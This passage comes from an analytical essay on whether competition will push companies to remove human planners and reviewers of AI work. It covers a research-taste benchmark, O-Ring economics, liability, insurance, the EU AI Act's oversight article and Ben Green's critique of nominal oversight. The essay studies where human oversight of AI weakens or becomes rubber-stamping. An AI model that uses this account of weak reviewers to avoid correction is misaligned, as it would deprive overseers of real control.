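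A company might easily automate encouragement. Insisting on a hard target takes some judgment about which goals are worth the effort, and AI did less well on a direct test of such judgment. In *TASTE* (August 2026), Baig, Joren and Benton had models choose the better of two AI safety research proposals in 92 pairs. The best model agreed with experts' labels 60% of the time, against an estimated 77% for people. With only 92 pairs, the uncertainty range for the model's score is about 50%, which is chance, to 69%. Sarah Wang repeated the test in November with three newer models, and two scored near chance and one below it. Models have apparently improved less at choosing between proposals than at mathematics.

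The test treats the experts' opinion as correct. A model with better judgment than theirs would lose marks whenever it rightly disagreed with them, and only the results of the research could show who was right. Poor taste may also matter less when ideas are quick to try. If agents could carry out all the proposals in a week, nobody would need to choose between them. An online shop could build ten features and keep those that increase sales, though some customers would have to use the failed ones during the test.

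The evidence therefore supports the premise about planning when someone has set a clear goal and success is easy to check. The support is much weaker when the planner's main job is to choose the goal, which is also when removing the human planner would change the most.

### Whether human judgment becomes more valuable

Some economists expect partial automation to make the remaining human work more valuable. *O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) uses Kremer's model, in which the quality of a product is calculated by multiplying the qualities of all the tasks that go into it. The paper adds the assumption that a worker has limited time, so automating one task gives her more time to do the others well.

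In a simple version, the engineer divides her day equally between writing and reviewing code, and does each at a quality of 0.5. The product's quality is 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25. If an AI takes over the writing, she can spend the whole day reviewing and reach a quality of 1. Even if the AI writes at a quality of only 0.3, the product's quality rises from 0.25 to 0.3. Her last task, reviewing, is then harder to automate than writing was, because she gives it her full attention. A second AI would need a quality close to 1 to replace her, or a little less once the company counts her wages.

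This is a good reason to doubt that competition will remove people smoothly, one task after another. But the calculation assumes that the engineer would review better with more time. If her quality stays at 0.6 however long she spends, the second AI only has to exceed 0.6. Gans and Goldfarb also find that companies may automate several tasks together, because automating one changes the benefit of automating the others, so a person could keep a valuable job for years and then lose all of it at once.

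In *We Won't Be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) considers what happens once computers can do all economically valuable work. He separates bottleneck work, which is essential for growth, from supplementary work, which is not. People who do bottleneck work that machines can't yet do may earn more for a time. But as computing power grows, machines take over all the bottleneck work, and people keep only some of the supplementary work. Wages approach the cost of the computing that could replace workers, and workers' share of national income approaches zero.

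The two papers mostly describe different stages. While AI lacks good judgment, a company gains by keeping people who have it and giving them less other work. But high pay for judgment also rewards anyone who can automate it, as Coey argued about weak links generally, so scarcity can protect the planner only until her judgment is automated.

### Liability, insurers and customers

Liability makes a company pay for more of the harm it causes, which affects whether it drops review. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected the argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. In the example of the company with 1,000 tasks, if liability raised the company's share of each loss from half to all of it, the company would drop review only if an error cost less than 31 in total,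 rather than 62.

A liable company still does not have to employ a human reviewer. It can pay the claims, buy an AI checker or stop offering the riskiest service. It will hire a reviewer only if that reduces its losses more cheaply than the alternatives. Liability also works poorly when nobody can trace the harm or when the damages exceed the company's assets.

Insurance could help with large losses, because an insurer that might have to pay 200,000 has a reason to ask how the company checks its work. In November 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that several American insurers, including AIG and WR Berkley, had asked regulators for permission to exclude some AI-related claims from their policies. A company without cover must bear the loss from a rare disaster itself, which gives it a reason to be careful. An insurer could also require that a person review the work, but it would have little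 reason to keep that condition if it found that companies with human review made just as many claims as those without.

Customers can give companies a reason to keep the reviewer by paying more for reviewed work. If they paid 1 for a reviewed task and only 0.2 for an unreviewed one, the company would earn 200 − 30L without review and 100 − L with it, so dropping the reviewer would be more profitable only if an error cost less than about 3.4. Some clients of doctors, lawyers and auditors may well pay for a person who will answer for the result. But they usually can't see how carefully that person worked, so a firm could charge for human review and have someone sign without reading.

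### Legal requirements and Green's criticism

A law that binds every competitor weakens the argument most directly, because no company gains an advantage by dropping the person. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, disregard its output and stop it, and must remain aware of automation bias. High-risk uses include many systems for hiring, credit scoring and border control. When a system identifies someone from biometric data at a distance, two people must generally confirm the match separately before anyone acts on it.

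These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but EU lawmakers have since agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for most high-risk uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. Article 14 also does not cover most commercial work. For example, an online shop that lets agents change its discounts does not need an overseer under it. Apart from the rule on biometric matches, the article mostly requires that someone be able to intervene, and a company can often meet that requirement without making the system wait for a person.

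States have no common authority to enforce such a rule in war. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (November 2026) reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Presidents Trump and Xi had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. No written statement released after the talks included that agreement. China's account, quoted in Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026), said more generally that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control".

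An agreement of this kind addresses the right problem, since neither side would have to fear that the other was gaining speed, but it would be hard to verify. Inspectors can count missiles, but a Patriot crew can switch the same launcher between waiting for approval and firing automatically. "Involved" could also mean approving each shot or approving a list of a thousand targets. The Pentagon's policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" but does not require a person to approve every shot.

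In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 such policies and found that they depend on people to do things that research suggests they can't do reliably, such as noticing when an algorithm is wrong. He argues that the policies therefore lend legitimacy to flawed algorithms and let agencies and vendors shift responsibility onto the person who was supposed to catch the mistake.

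Green would put the burden on the institution instead. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm and show evidence that its proposed form of oversight works. The public could then review the plan and reject it. Under this standard, a company would have to show a regulator something like the measured share of planted faults its reviewers catch, because naming a reviewer would not be enough.

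His criticism applies most strongly to people who approve a stream of individual outputs, and it does not show that oversight is always empty. In the study of brain scans, the AI's false marks did not mislead the very experienced readers. A trained reviewer of a few risky cases also has more time for each than someone who must approve everything. The AI Act requires organisations that use high-risk systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. This is a better safeguard than merely having a person present, although the Act does not require the organisations to show how many errors the overseers catch.

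### Removal, nominal presence and promotion

Competition could lead to three different results for the engineer. Her shop might remove her and let agents choose, build and release the features. It might keep her in a nominal role, approving changes she has no time to read. Or it might promote her to making fewer, larger decisions, such as which markets to enter, how much the shop may lose on a discount and which kinds of change need her approval.

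In the company with 1,000 tasks, a reviewer who approves everything unread leaves all 30 errors in place. The company gets the same results as it would without her, but it pays her wages and can blame her for the errors. It has little reason to keep such a reviewer unless a law, customer or insurer requires one and doesn't check what she does. A badly designed requirement can therefore keep a person in the job without providing the protection it was meant to provide.

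Promoting people to larger decisions gives the company most of the speed it would gain from removing them. The researchers who held Claude to an ambitious target directed a great deal of work with a few sentences. Users of Claude Code may be making a similar shift, since they reject its plans far more often than its permission requests. If those rejections improve the plans, people are giving up small decisions while keeping their influence over large ones.

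Promotion and nominal presence can look alike from outside, because in both the person makes few visible changes to a large amount of work. A company could tell them apart by planting a bad plan among the real ones, as Anthropic planted dangerous commands, and seeing whether the person rejects it. The company would also have to give her enough time and information to do so, and an agent's monthly summary of its own work may not be enough.

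People promoted to setting targets and limits may not keep that role either. Once agents can do it well, companies face the same competitive pressure to delegate those decisions, and in Hendrycks's story they go on to delegate open-ended goals. But a person who makes one decision a week barely slows the system down. Removing her would save a salary and perhaps avoid some poor decisions, but it would add almost no speed, which is the argument's main reason for removing people.
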